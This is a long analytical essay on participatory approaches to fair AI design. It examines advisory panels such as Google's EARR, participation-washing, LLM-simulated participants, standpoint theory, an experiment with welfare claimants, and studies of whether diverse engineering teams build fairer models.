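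Workshops also break down when participants object to having the system at all. One of the Dutch interviewees complained that citizens had given "a general no to technology" instead of asking a targeted question. Yet a resident who wants no fraud model has clearly answered the first question in Madaio and colleagues' checklist, which is whether the system should exist.

An advisory panel meets repeatedly, so its members can learn how a system works and notice whether the team acted on their earlier advice. The organisation makes the decisions, and it usually chooses the members and the questions they consider. A panel has the least influence when the team never consults it on the decision that matters, or does so only after announcing a launch date.

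An employee can contribute knowledge every day, including on matters too small to take to a panel. The former teacher in the toolkit study did not need a consultation to question the data on parents' education. But an employee's manager can overrule her. In *Making AI Inclusive*, a guide from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Park reports that most of the practitioners interviewed had come to participatory work through a personal commitment to social equity. Their commitment had an effect only where the employer supported it with resources, and some were frustrated by the extra time it took to persuade project managers of the value of outside opinions. Employees can have more power when they act together, as in UTOPIA, an early participatory design project in which workers had a legal agreement backed by their trade unions.

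A body with a veto can stop a system, but Amsterdam's council of benefit claimants could only advise against a fraud model. The Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California, has more power than most panels but also lacks a veto. A city ordinance requires the elected city council to consider the commission's recommendation before approving surveillance technology, and to find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

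The commission's difficulties would probably also affect a body with a real veto, which would still need information to decide how to vote. The commission's nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff to gather information from city departments, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested. Exceptions can also weaken a veto. A 2021 Detroit ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology, but the police may act without approval in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves.

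### Google's Equitable AI Research Roundtable

Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)*, describe an advisory panel that has operated at Google since 2019. Its first members were mainly professors, researchers and directors from universities and nonprofits who worked on subjects such as education, law, criminal justice, health and disability. Google's organisers looked for people with a background in evidence-based research and agreed to pay them for their time and expertise.

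The organisers want members with lived experience as well as academic knowledge. Some members may well belong to the groups they discuss, but the selection criteria favour people who have studied a problem professionally. A benefit claimant with no research background would be unlikely to join. The panel is therefore better able to offer domain expertise about inequality than first-hand accounts of it.

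A session usually begins when a product team asks the organisers for help, such as with deciding which harms to fix first. The organisers help the team prepare a presentation and discussion questions. The team then tells panel members how the product works and what failures it has already found, which participants in ordinary user research would not normally learn. Panel members suggest harms the team has missed and ways to reduce them. Afterwards the team has notes to work from, and it sometimes holds follow-up meetings or builds a set of test cases meant to make the model fail.

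In one session, teams wanted the panel to validate methods of estimating people's demographic characteristics so that they could compare a product's performance across groups. The members were more concerned about whether people would trust a large technology company with such data, given how others had misused it in the past. More accurate estimates would not resolve that concern, but without the data, the teams could not make the comparison. At Google, the panel does not decide whether the audit is worth the intrusion.

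Smith-Loud and colleagues say they never intended the panel to have a veto. It is also not a formal part of the company's AI governance, although the governance process refers teams to it. After a session, a team may broaden its data, drop a troublesome use, change how it communicates with users, or do nothing.

The article offers reasonable evidence that the panel changed how some teams framed their questions. It does not compare any product's fairness before and after a session, so whether the products became fairer is unknown. The panel's organisers and members wrote the article, and they describe the expected outputs as "admittedly ill-defined".

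### Participation that changes nothing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", which means involving outsiders in ways that make an organisation look inclusive but don't change its decisions. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. According to *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), work includes supplying data without consent or pay, consultation includes one-off focus groups, and justice requires a lasting relationship in which communities help decide whether and how to build a model. Google's panel has a lasting relationship but no power over those decisions.

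Birhane and colleagues point to an earlier example from the 1970s and 1980s, when large American companies invited office workers to help design the technology they would use. The companies wanted better products at lower cost, and consumers did benefit, but the arrangement did not have to benefit the workers who took part and was very unlikely to empower them.

This history supports the critics' argument about power, but it also suggests that participation without power can be useful. A panel of borrowers with no authority might tell a lender why its model rejects good applicants, which might help the lender improve it. But the panel could do little if its members thought the lender should not be using a model to score people. The lender would be participation-washing if it presented the panel's advice on the model's errors as the borrowers' consent to the model.

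Pandey and Saxena argue that record-keeping makes this almost inevitable. Institutions document participation through attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports, which can record a preference about data security but not the view that a system should not exist. They call this the "legibility trap". At a Detroit council meeting in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using racially biased facial recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councillor answered that victims of crime wanted any available tool, and the council renewed the contract. In Pandey and Saxena's reading, the council turned an argument about race and surveillance into one preference to weigh against another.

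However, their evidence consists of documents from only three places, which they chose to illustrate the argument. Documents can show what an institution acknowledged, but they are a weaker guide to everything that participants changed. For example, an official might quietly drop an input after a difficult meeting and leave no record of it.

Those who still favour participation have proposed changes to its timing, pay and decision rights. On timing, *The urban right to AI* (2026) observes that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it starts after a team has fixed its objectives and data. Park wants teams to plan participation before development begins and to consider whether participants can change the stages at which they take part. This would help with the Dutch projects, where developers had often settled the important questions alone, but participants can still lack power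 when they are involved early.

Park suggests that, besides paying people to attend, organisations consider how to credit contributors, whether to share profits with them and whether people can withdraw their data. Payment lets people with hourly jobs attend, but it also makes participants depend on the company they are meant to criticise, which is an argument for having someone outside the company control the money.

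The proposals differ most on decision rights. Where community members do not share in decisions directly, Park would give the staff who deal with them authority to act in their interests. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) examines participation brokers, who are in a similar position and have to manage the power imbalance between data scientists and participants. Curto and Comim, in *Fairness* (2023), would give stakeholders more power. Stakeholders agree on what fairness means before any design work, and if they conclude that nobody needs the system, the developer should not build it. The weakness is that the development team first identifies the stakeholders, so a company could choose people likely to agree with it. Curto and Comim leave testing the process to later case studies.

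Control over data is another source of power. *Terms of Care* (2026) reports work with three disability organisations on community licences, which set terms for the use of a community's data. A group that can withhold data a developer needs has more influence than one that can only object. The study did not follow the licences over time, so it is too early to know whether developers will accept the terms or get their data elsewhere.

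*The urban right to AI* calls for rights that people can enforce. Pandey and Saxena doubt that law alone will be enough, because officials must still document their compliance and will again favour participation that is easy to document. Oakland's experience suggests that their doubt is only partly justified. The ordinance did not make the police cooperative, but it gave critics grounds to go to court, unlike Allegheny County's six meetings.

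### Models with no fixed set of affected people

All these arrangements depend on someone being able to work out whom to invite. The lender can identify the people its model affects because they apply for its loans. But people might use a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to draft a landlord's letter or summarise a patient's notes. Its developer cannot list the affected tenants and patients in advance, and they may never learn that a model was involved.

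The developer of a general-purpose model also has no single decision to ask participants about. A loan model approves or refuses applications, but a model that writes letters, recipes and computer code has no such outcome to compare across groups. Participants can discuss general principles, such as avoiding stereotypes, but a tenant's knowledge of what happens after a missed rent payment is hard to turn into a principle for every use. Responsibility is also split between the company that trains the model, which may know nothing about the housing office that adopts it, and the housing office, which cannot change decisions made in training.

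Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI is an example of participation at this level. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot's behaviour, and the company trained a model on the results. *The urban right to AI* credits the project with bringing conflicts between values into the open. But the participants were members of the public with no particular experience of the situations in which people might use the model, and people in other countries had no vote.

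*Participation in the age of foundation models* concludes that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for every purpose. It proposes that most participation take place closer to where a model is used. People in one field, such as healthcare or finance, would develop shared rules and technical tools for adapting general models, and those affected by a particular application would then influence how an organisation uses it. Borrowers, for example, could influence how a lender uses a model, but they still could not change what the underlying model had learned about people like them.

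### Simulated participants

Some researchers and companies have proposed using language models in place of the people a system affects. A developer could instruct a model to answer as a 60-year-old claimant with impaired vision, then repeat this for hundreds of invented people in an afternoon. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew and colleagues reviewed proposals to replace human participants and found that the motives included lower costs and more diverse data. They argue that replacing people conflicts with the reasons for involving them, which include representing them and understanding their lives.

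Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested how well models portray social groups in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). Their studies covered four models, 16 demographic identities and 3,200 human participants. They compared the models' answers with answers from members of each group and from outsiders imagining what members would say. For several identities, the models' answers were more like the outsiders' answers.

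The researchers trace this to how models learn. Online text seldom states who wrote it, so a model given the words "blind person" may be drawing on what sighted people have written about blindness. Training also rewards likely answers over unusual ones, so a model's repeated answers varied less than those of real group members. The missing variation may be the most useful part for a fairness team, because engineers are least likely to think of the applicant with an unusual problem.

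The study tested older models, including GPT-4, so the size of the effect may have changed. Wang and colleagues found that some adjustments helped, such as using a name associated with a group instead of stating the identity, but none removed the problem. They think simulation can supplement human participants, for instance in a pilot study. A lender could use simulated borrowers to find confusing questions before a workshop, then ask real borrowers the improved questions.

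## The arguments for and against relying on lived experience

Advocates of participation disagree about what a lender would lose if it used simulated borrowers and never spoke to real ones. It might lose facts that only borrowers know, people with a strong reason to look for faults, or a check on mistakes that all its engineers make. The borrowers might also lose out, because they would have no influence over a system used to judge them. These are four separate arguments, and evidence for one may not support the others.

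Writers often conflate the argument that lived experience provides knowledge with the argument that more people should have a say. In *Rethinking Holistic AI Development Through Social Diversity*, Leone, Taramasso and Siri call social diversity a condition for producing sound knowledge and expect it to make AI more equitable and trustworthy. They propose design workshops with at least 40% of participants from marginalised groups. Such a quota gives more people a say but doesn't show what any of them knows. The supporting evidence is preliminary and comes from a single European project.

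### What each argument assumes and predicts

The premises of the knowledge argument are that people in a situation learn things about it that outsiders do not know, that these things affect whether the system is fair, and that the team cannot easily find them out another way. For example, a benefits model might treat a missed appointment as a sign of fraud, but a claimant may know that the appointment letters often arrive late.

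The motivation argument holds that the people a system can hurt will look hardest for its faults. It doesn't assume that they have special knowledge, because it holds that anyone who looked hard enough could find most of the faults. An engineer with a deadline may stop after one test finds no problems, while a claimant whose rent depends on the model has reason to keep looking. If motivation were the only reason lived experience helped, a company could get the same benefit by paying people the system doesn't affect well enough to search as hard.

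The argument from different errors is about groups. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, explain that people from different backgrounds draw on different knowledge and picture problems differently, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers miss a randomly chosen harm with probabilities p and q, then

P(both miss it) = pq + c,

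where c is the covariance of their misses, which is positive when they tend to overlook the same things. Two engineers who each miss 30% of harms, and always the same ones, have c = 0.21, so together they still miss 30%. If a borrower who misses half of all harms, but for unrelated reasons (c = 0), replaces one of them, the pair misses only 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. The borrower improves the result despite being the worse reviewer.

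Lived experience helps a team only if the team follows up a concern that one person raises. If two engineers and a borrower review a lending system by majority vote, the engineers will outvote the borrower on any problem they both miss. Fazelpour and Fleisher criticise majority voting among annotators for this reason. They also expect diversity to make little difference in routine tasks and accept that it can cause friction.

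The rights argument is that people should have some influence over decisions that seriously affect them, whether or not it improves the decisions. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, write that people subject to automated public decisions lose agency and find it hard to assert their rights because they cannot see how the system works. By this argument, a benefits office that excluded claimants would wrong them even if its model did well on every fairness measure. The argument does not specify how much influence is enough.

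| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Affected people notice harms and false assumptions that outsiders miss even when the outsiders try hard, but only in situations they know | Outsiders who try equally hard notice the same things |
| Motivation | Affected people search longer and find more, and outsiders catch up if someone pays them enough | Affected people search no harder, or a gap remains when effort is equal |
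| Different errors | A mixed group misses fewer problems than a uniform one, even if the newcomers are individually no better | The newcomers overlook the same problems as everyone else |
| Right to a say | Nothing about accuracy or fairness measures | No finding about outcomes, since the argument is about who should have influence |

### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory is the most developed defence of the knowledge argument. It holds that disadvantaged social positions can give people an advantage in knowing about injustice. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, traces the theory to Hegel's discussion of master and slave and to Marxist theories of what workers could see about a class society. Several feminist thinkers adapted the idea in the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* describes the advantage as a "double vision" that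 life at the margins can give people in some circumstances.

Harding's argument begins with people's daily activities. She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who observed that women's cooking, cleaning and care freed men in ruling groups to spend their time on abstract work. The better women did this work, the less those men recognised it as work. A sociologist who starts from women's lives will ask why this work falls to them, a question that might never occur to someone who starts from the men's lives. The answer may lie outside women's lives, for example in policymakers' decisions. Harding therefore treats marginalised lives as a source of questions that anyone can take up.

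Harding also thinks a discipline's ordinary methods are too weak to detect an assumption that nearly all its members share. The lender's code reviews have the same weakness. A second engineer will probably notice a mistyped threshold, but not the assumption that anyone who misses a payment is careless with money. She says that starting from marginalised lives is necessary, but not sufficient, for making research as objective as possible. "Necessary" seems too strong for much of a development team's work, such as removing duplicate records.

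*Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2003) distinguishes a social location from a standpoint. A social location is a person's place in a system of power, which shapes their experiences and the concepts they have for interpreting them. A standpoint is a critical awareness, gained through effort, of how that place affects their own knowledge and other people's. Wylie denies that all members of a group share some essential way of knowing, or that disadvantaged people automatically know more.

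Her main illustration is Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a murder mystery by Barbara Neely. Blanche's rich white employers talk in front of her as if she were not there, so she hears things that outsiders never would. She checks what she hears with other domestic workers, and has become good at reading employers' motives because her living depends on it. A novel can show how a low position could produce better evidence, but not how often this happens. Collins (1986), in *Learning from the Outsider Within*, argues that many Black women scholars have made similar use of their marginal position in universities.

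Drawing on the philosopher Uma Narayan, Wylie also points out that oppression often includes being shut out of education, so people may understand its daily effects without understanding its causes. Factory workers may know how managers get more work out of them, but not why the owners moved the factory to their town. Similarly, a claimant may know what a stopped payment does to a family without knowing whether the model, a caseworker or a typing error stopped it.

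In philosophy, the achievement thesis is the claim that people must work to gain a standpoint. Fazelpour and Fleisher say people do this by joining members of an oppressed group in reflecting on and resisting that oppression, and that outsiders can do it too. They warn that a team that merely recruits more annotators from a marginalised group may gain false confidence, because the recruits may never have had the chance to develop the relevant expertise. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) points out that how much a standpoint helps with a given task is an empirical question.

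The case for relying on lived experience is hard to assess, partly because philosophers disagree about what counts as a standpoint. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, discusses Liam Kofi Bright's worry that "achieving" a standpoint can come to mean agreeing with academics. Bright would define a group's standpoint as whatever view would win a vote among its affected members. Milanovich replies that this gives up standpoint theory's critical purpose, since an unjust society can shape people's beliefs, but acknowledges that theorists have not agreed on how people achieve a standpoint. A development team could estimate Bright's version with a survey. The traditional version requires someone to judge who has reflected enough to have achieved a standpoint, and a company making that judgement could dismiss anyone whose views it found inconvenient.

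### An experiment with benefit claimants

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested whether people who do not claim benefits can work out what claimants want. Across three studies, they asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for faster decisions from an AI system that handles benefit applications.

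One study surveyed 987 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, 20% of whom said they were claimants. Each participant considered 36 versions of an AI program. These decided claims one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks on average, but made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half, chosen at random, answered from their own position as claimants or non-claimants, and the rest answered from the other group's.

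Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points. Non-claimants who put themselves in claimants' place overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points. They would have been off by about 5.9 points if they had given their own views, so imagining claimants' views does not seem to have made their estimates more accurate. Claimants did only slightly better, underestimating non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

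Participants in that study had no financial reason to predict well, but those in the British study earned an extra 3p for each prediction within five points of the other group's average. Of the 1,462 British participants, 48% received Universal Credit, a state benefit. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.7). Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

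This is evidence against the view that outsiders misjudge claimants only because they do not try, but it is not strong because the payments were tiny. Someone who predicted all 20 British trade-offs correctly would have earned 60p, or £1.20 if the payment also covered a second question about trust in government.

The third study had 800 American participants, half of them claimants, who chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half the weight that non-claimants did. A well-meaning engineer who assumes that people short of money mainly want a quick answer could therefore build the wrong system. But claimants judged the other group's preferences less well here. They underestimated the importance of accuracy to non-claimants by 8.0 percentage points, while non-claimants overestimated its importance to claimants by 4.9 points. Non-claimants did worse on speed, overestimating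 its importance to claimants.

The results support the premise that affected people know things others do not, but only about their own preferences. Because Dong and colleagues measured preferences, claimants' own answers were correct by definition. The study did not ask claimants to predict what other claimants would say, and a single claimant on a development team might misjudge the rest. The results also do not show whether she would be better than an engineer at spotting a biased input. The team would learn claimants' preferences more reliably by surveying several hundred of them than by hiring one.

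The British study also found that non-claimants who had received other benefits in the past, or who knew current claimants, did not predict noticeably better than other non-claimants. This complicates the knowledge argument, because past experience should have helped if it gives people lasting insight. People may forget what claiming was like, or other benefits may differ too much from Universal Credit. Either would be a reason to be cautious about relying on a colleague who claimed benefits ten years ago.

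### Disagreement, single cases and being told

One objection is that members of a group disagree. Claimants in the experiment were less willing than non-claimants on average, but teams cannot infer from an average what any particular claimant wants. Bright's imaginary vote produces one answer but silences minorities within the group, such as disabled claimants. Fazelpour and Fleisher would have teams collect people's reasons along with their judgements and record disagreements. This should work well for factual disputes, such as whether letters arrive late, because people can produce evidence. It will not settle whether speed matters more than accuracy, since two claimants can give equally good reasons and still want different things.

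One person's experience may also be unusual. Standpoint theorists can answer with Harding's point that experience supplies questions. For example, one late letter proves that letters can arrive late, and the office's records can then show how often they do. If this is right, lived experience should help teams most in listing possible harms and least in estimating how common each one is.

Another objection is that affected people have special knowledge but do not need to be on the team, because they can tell the engineers what they know. Once a claimant has told the engineers about the letters, for example, the engineers know about them too. The experiment by Dong and colleagues does not count against this objection, because the non-claimants had to imagine claimants' views without being told what claimants had said.

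Still, developers may not learn what they need from people's own accounts. *Equity Bias* (2026) applies two ideas from philosophy to AI. Testimonial injustice occurs when listeners give someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the concepts to make sense of an experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for instance, a woman could describe what her boss had done and still struggle to explain what was wrong with it. A claimant may also leave out the letters simply because she assumes the engineers already know about them.

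These replies show that explaining lived experience to others takes time and a willing listener, but not that it is impossible. Many standpoint theorists hold that outsiders can achieve a standpoint too, so they can hardly claim that it is impossible. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, criticises the idea that privileged people cannot understand oppression, which she treats as an excuse for ignorance. The objection therefore works fairly well against the claim that a team must include affected people, but it gives the team no reason to avoid asking them about their experience.

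### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò objects to how people put standpoint theory into practice. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he describes a journalist who abandoned a story and offered him her notes because he is Black and she is not. The story was about a poor, segregated community, and neither of them had grown up in one like it. His parents had entered the United States as skilled workers, and their advantages helped him into selective classes, university and eventually a professorship. This background separated him from the people in the story, and it also made the journalist likely to be talking to him.

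Táíwò argues that few people from disadvantaged groups get into the rooms where powerful people make decisions, and that those who do tend to differ from the rest of their group in exactly the ways that helped them get in. If everyone else then defers to them, the group's better-off members gain control of its agenda, which he calls elite capture. Deference also lets the people who defer avoid responsibility for the decision.

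AI teams are especially prone to this problem because they hire for scarce technical skills. Someone who grew up on benefits and became a data scientist has valuable experience, but may never have dealt with an automated benefits system. Consultation also favors some people over others, as the preference for researchers on Google's advisory panel shows. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have developed a standpoint. But these people have also come through a selection process, so the recommendation may replace one kind of elite with another.

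Elite members may still be useful, since *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* suggests that they might have much the same incentives as other members to understand and criticise oppression, even though their experiences differ. If so, Táíwò's objection weakens the knowledge argument more than the motivation argument. He does not reject standpoint theory himself, and he concedes that deferring to the person in the room is often better than what happened before. But he would rather build new institutions that are accountable to people currently outside the room.

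### Domain expertise under the same test

Táíwò's example of a new room is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, where residents and scientists needed each other. The city changed its water source in April 2014, and within a month residents were reporting discoloured, foul-smelling tap water. Michigan's environment department, which had fifty trained scientists, said the water was safe. It later produced a report that kept the overall lead level within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents could tell that something was wrong but could not measure the lead themselves. They collected their own samples, and scientists with laboratories helped them prove that the official report was false.

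The knowledge argument therefore applies to experts at least as well as to affected people. Caseworkers and doctors see enough cases to judge how common a problem is. But Flint also shows that expertise does not guarantee motivation. The department's scientists had the skills to find the lead, but their employer was defending a decision the authorities had already made. A benefits agency's own fraud specialists could be in a similar position when they review its fraud model.

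Experts probably make different errors from engineers, so adding an expert helps a team that has none. Adding more experts from the same profession will help less if their training gave them the same blind spots. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) explains that feminist theories of knowledge arose partly in response to this problem in professions such as the natural sciences, where a largely white and male group treated its own way of seeing as the objective one.

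*Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same charge about medicine and disability, arguing that many AI systems borrow medical categories that treat disability as a defect, and then try to make disabled people behave like everyone else. Examples include software that corrects stuttered speech and systems that train autistic people to maintain eye contact. Developers also let non-disabled people decide what counts as a correct answer. They have trained tools for blind people on sighted people's descriptions, and tested sign language systems against hearing interpreters. A speech therapist who understands how stuttering develops could still be wrong to assume that a person who stutters wants software to remove it.

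Tang and colleagues offer a framework and case studies, so they do not measure how often professional bias harms a system or whether disabled designers would avoid it. Some of their evidence also favours the professions. Clinicians have repeatedly challenged the standard diagnostic categories, and some now advocate starting from a patient's needs instead. The profession was able to question an assumption that many of its members shared, although campaigns by disabled people may have helped.

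The rights argument gives experts much less support. A caseworker whose job the model will change can claim a say as someone it affects, but a doctor hired to check labels has no such claim. Her place on the project depends on whether she knows something useful.

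## Whether diverse development teams write fairer models

If engineers from different groups make different mistakes, a mixed team should build a better model than a uniform one. If people look harder for faults that could hurt them, women should build models that treat women more fairly, even when they work alone. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested both ideas by giving about 400 machine learning engineers the same assignment and comparing the models they built.

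### One assignment, 400 engineers

About four-fifths of the engineers were students on a machine learning bootcamp at a research university, where the assignment was graded homework. The rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average, compared with 1.2 years for the students. Each engineer built a model to predict people's maths ability from the biographical details on a job application, then ran it on 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The models made 8.2 million predictions in total. All 20,000 had taken a standard international test of adult skills, so Cowgill and colleagues could check the predictions against real scores.

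They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

1. The first group received biased training data.
2. The second received representative data.
3. The third received the biased data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for an unrepresentative sample.

The bias came from the choice of people in the data. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the trial's public registration, describes a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. If women with high scores rarely appear in such a dataset, a model will learn that being a woman predicts a low score. This is worse than a shortage of women's records, because collecting more records in the same way would reinforce the mistake.

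Cowgill and colleagues also audited the models by giving them pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex. Any difference between the two predictions had to come from the model's use of sex. A model could pass this audit and still discriminate through other inputs, such as career breaks. Comparing predictions with the real test scores can reveal that a model underrates women even when it doesn't use sex as an input.

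Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of representative data came from its effect on the engineers, who worked longer on their models and responded more to incentives when they had good data. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that engineers are more willing to work an extra hour with better data because that hour achieves more.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered, but it did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most engineers in that group did not follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Those who understood the paper may have been better engineers to begin with. Still, these results suggest that the engineers mainly struggled with how to correct bias, since telling them it might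 exist was not enough.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female and minority engineers wrote less biased models than other engineers. They also found no evidence that models were less biased when written by engineers who showed little implicit bias on a test of how strongly people associate men with careers.

The finding that data mattered most depends partly on how biased the supplied data were. If the data had been less biased, differences between engineers might have accounted for a larger share of the total. But those differences would still have had to exist, and the experiment showed no sign that they were related to sex or ethnicity.

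### The engineers it did not include

The engineers were 71% men and 29% women. With roughly 116 women, or 29 in each of the four groups, the experiment could detect a large difference but perhaps not a modest one. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, about 20 people or five per group. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Black engineers write models that are fairer to Black applicants, particularly as its audits changed only the applicant's sex.

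The result for "minority" engineers is also hard to interpret, because the published four-page summary does not define the word. East Asian engineers made up 52% of the sample, white engineers 28% and Indian engineers 15%. If "minority" means everyone who is not white, the comparison is mostly between white and Asian engineers. If it excludes Asian engineers, the result rests on about 20 people.

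The summary also gives no figure for the difference between men's and women's models and no margin of error. "No evidence" of a difference could therefore mean that the difference was close to zero or that the estimate was too rough to tell. In a CV dated May 2026, Cowgill (2026) lists the study as a 2020 conference publication and mentions no journal version.

A more basic limitation is that the engineers worked alone on a problem somebody else had defined. Many of the women had probably come across the stereotype that women are bad at maths, but an engineer can't work out from knowing the stereotype which women are missing from a spreadsheet. A woman who had helped plan the data collection might have objected to a dataset full of people who fit the stereotype, or asked why the employer wanted maths scores at all. Nobody in the experiment had the chance to do either, because the researchers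 had already chosen the data and the target.

The women were also unusual in having advanced technical training. Táíwò's point about who gets into the room applies to them, since their experience of maths may have little in common with that of the women whose scores they were predicting.

### Averaging two models

Cowgill and colleagues did find one advantage of diversity. Engineers from the same demographic group, especially men, tended to make similar errors. A man's model and a woman's model were about equally accurate but wrong about different people, so averaging their predictions gave better results than averaging those of two men.

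The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each model's random errors have variance 1, and the correlation between the two models' errors is r. The variance of the average is

¼ × (1 + 1 + 2r) = (1 + r) ÷ 2.

If the correlation r between two models' errors is 1, the models make the same errors and averaging them achieves nothing. If r is 0, averaging halves the variance. The summary does not report the correlations, so the values here are invented. Suppose each model has a variance of 1, and r is 0.6 for two engineers of the same sex and 0.2 for a man and a woman. The average of two men's models has a variance of 0.8 and the mixed pair's has 0.6, and larger teams gain more.

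| Models averaged | Variance of random error | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | b |
| Two men's | 0.8 | b |
| A man's and a woman's | 0.6 | b |
| Four men's | 0.7 | b |
| Two men's and two women's | 0.5 | b |

The last column shows why this does not make the model fairer. If every engineer learns from the same biased data and every model underrates women by b points, the average also underrates them by b points. The mean squared error for women is then b² + (1 + r) ÷ 2, and diversity reduces only the second term.

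Averaging a man's and a woman's models would reduce bias if the two were biased in opposite directions. If the man's model were more biased, averaging would improve on it, but the team would do better to use the woman's model alone. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that men's and women's models differed in either way.

Smaller random errors can still improve or worsen a fairness measure. Suppose an employer hires everyone whose predicted score is above a pass mark, and every qualified applicant's true score is one unit above it. The models underrate women by half a unit, and their random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. A single model passes 84% of qualified men and 69% of qualified women, so the equal opportunity difference is 0.15. Averaging a model built by a man with one built by a woman, when their random errors have a correlation of 0.2,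 raises these figures to 90% and 74%, and the difference grows to 0.16. If the qualified applicants were two units above the pass mark, the same averaging would cut the difference from about 0.04 to 0.02.

The claim that diverse teams reduce "bias" can mean either that they make fewer mistakes overall or that their mistakes fall less heavily on one group. The experiment supports the first claim, but only for teams that combine separate models. Employers would more often ask engineers to build one model together, and whether a mixed team does that better depends on what its members say to each other and who listens. The registration's public text includes a plan to compare engineers by demographic group but does not mention correlated errors, so the averaging result may have been an unplanned finding that another experiment should check.

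### How the study was retold

The news site VentureBeat first misreported the findings, then corrected its headline and text. The corrected article accurately says that individual engineers of different sexes and ethnicities were about equally biased. But it opens by saying that engineers' demographics "also play a role" in biased predictions, and later concludes that more diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases". A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that women and minorities write fairer code.

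We Count, a Canadian inclusive-design project, reprints the study's abstract in its online library entry *Biased Programmers?*, including the statement that there was no evidence that female or minority engineers were less biased. The entry's one-line summary nevertheless says the study stresses that diverse teams reduce the chance of compounding biases.

"Compounding" is misleading because biases do not add up when a team averages its predictions. If two models each underrate women by half a point, their average also underrates women by half a point. Cowgill and colleagues may have encouraged the mistake by writing that a team of two men will "double down" on its errors, although they were discussing accuracy. They are more careful in the abstract, where they write that averaging across groups improves performance.

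### Choosing features in pairs

A smaller experiment covered an earlier stage of development and did involve people working together. For *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues asked 54 software students to work in pairs on a fictional bank's loan-approval AI. Each pair discussed 24 features and rated each one's priority from 1 (do not build) to 4 (build now). Three reviewers had already classified eight of the features as good for fairness, eight as a risk to it and eight as neutral. One feature would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

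In 13 of the pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+. In the other 14, both students were heterosexual.

| Average decisions per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rejected (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Both of the above (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair features rejected or risky ones given top priority (out of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

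The LGBTQ-diverse pairs each rejected about one more risky feature, but were less likely to give fair features top priority. Overall, they averaged 0.42 more good decisions out of 16. Magalhães and colleagues call this pattern "meaningful and consistent", which overstates the result because the diverse pairs did worse on one of the two measures. The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was too small.

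The LGBTQ-diverse pairs might have been better at seeing risks, or they might just have given lower marks in general. Their scores for the eight neutral features could help separate these explanations, but the comparison leaves them out. The written comments offer some support for the first explanation, since LGBTQ-diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion and the others more about business goals. However, one LGBTQ-diverse pair wanted to increase the bank's profit, and one of the other pairs wanted to respect human rights and keep prejudice out of the system.

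The researchers paired the students at random. For good ethical reasons, they waited until after the task to ask about sexual orientation, then grouped the pairs by the answers. Because sexual orientation cannot be randomly assigned, the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as sex or interest in fairness. Magalhães and colleagues also asked about sex, race, disability and income, but chose sexual orientation because it divided the pairs into two groups of similar size.

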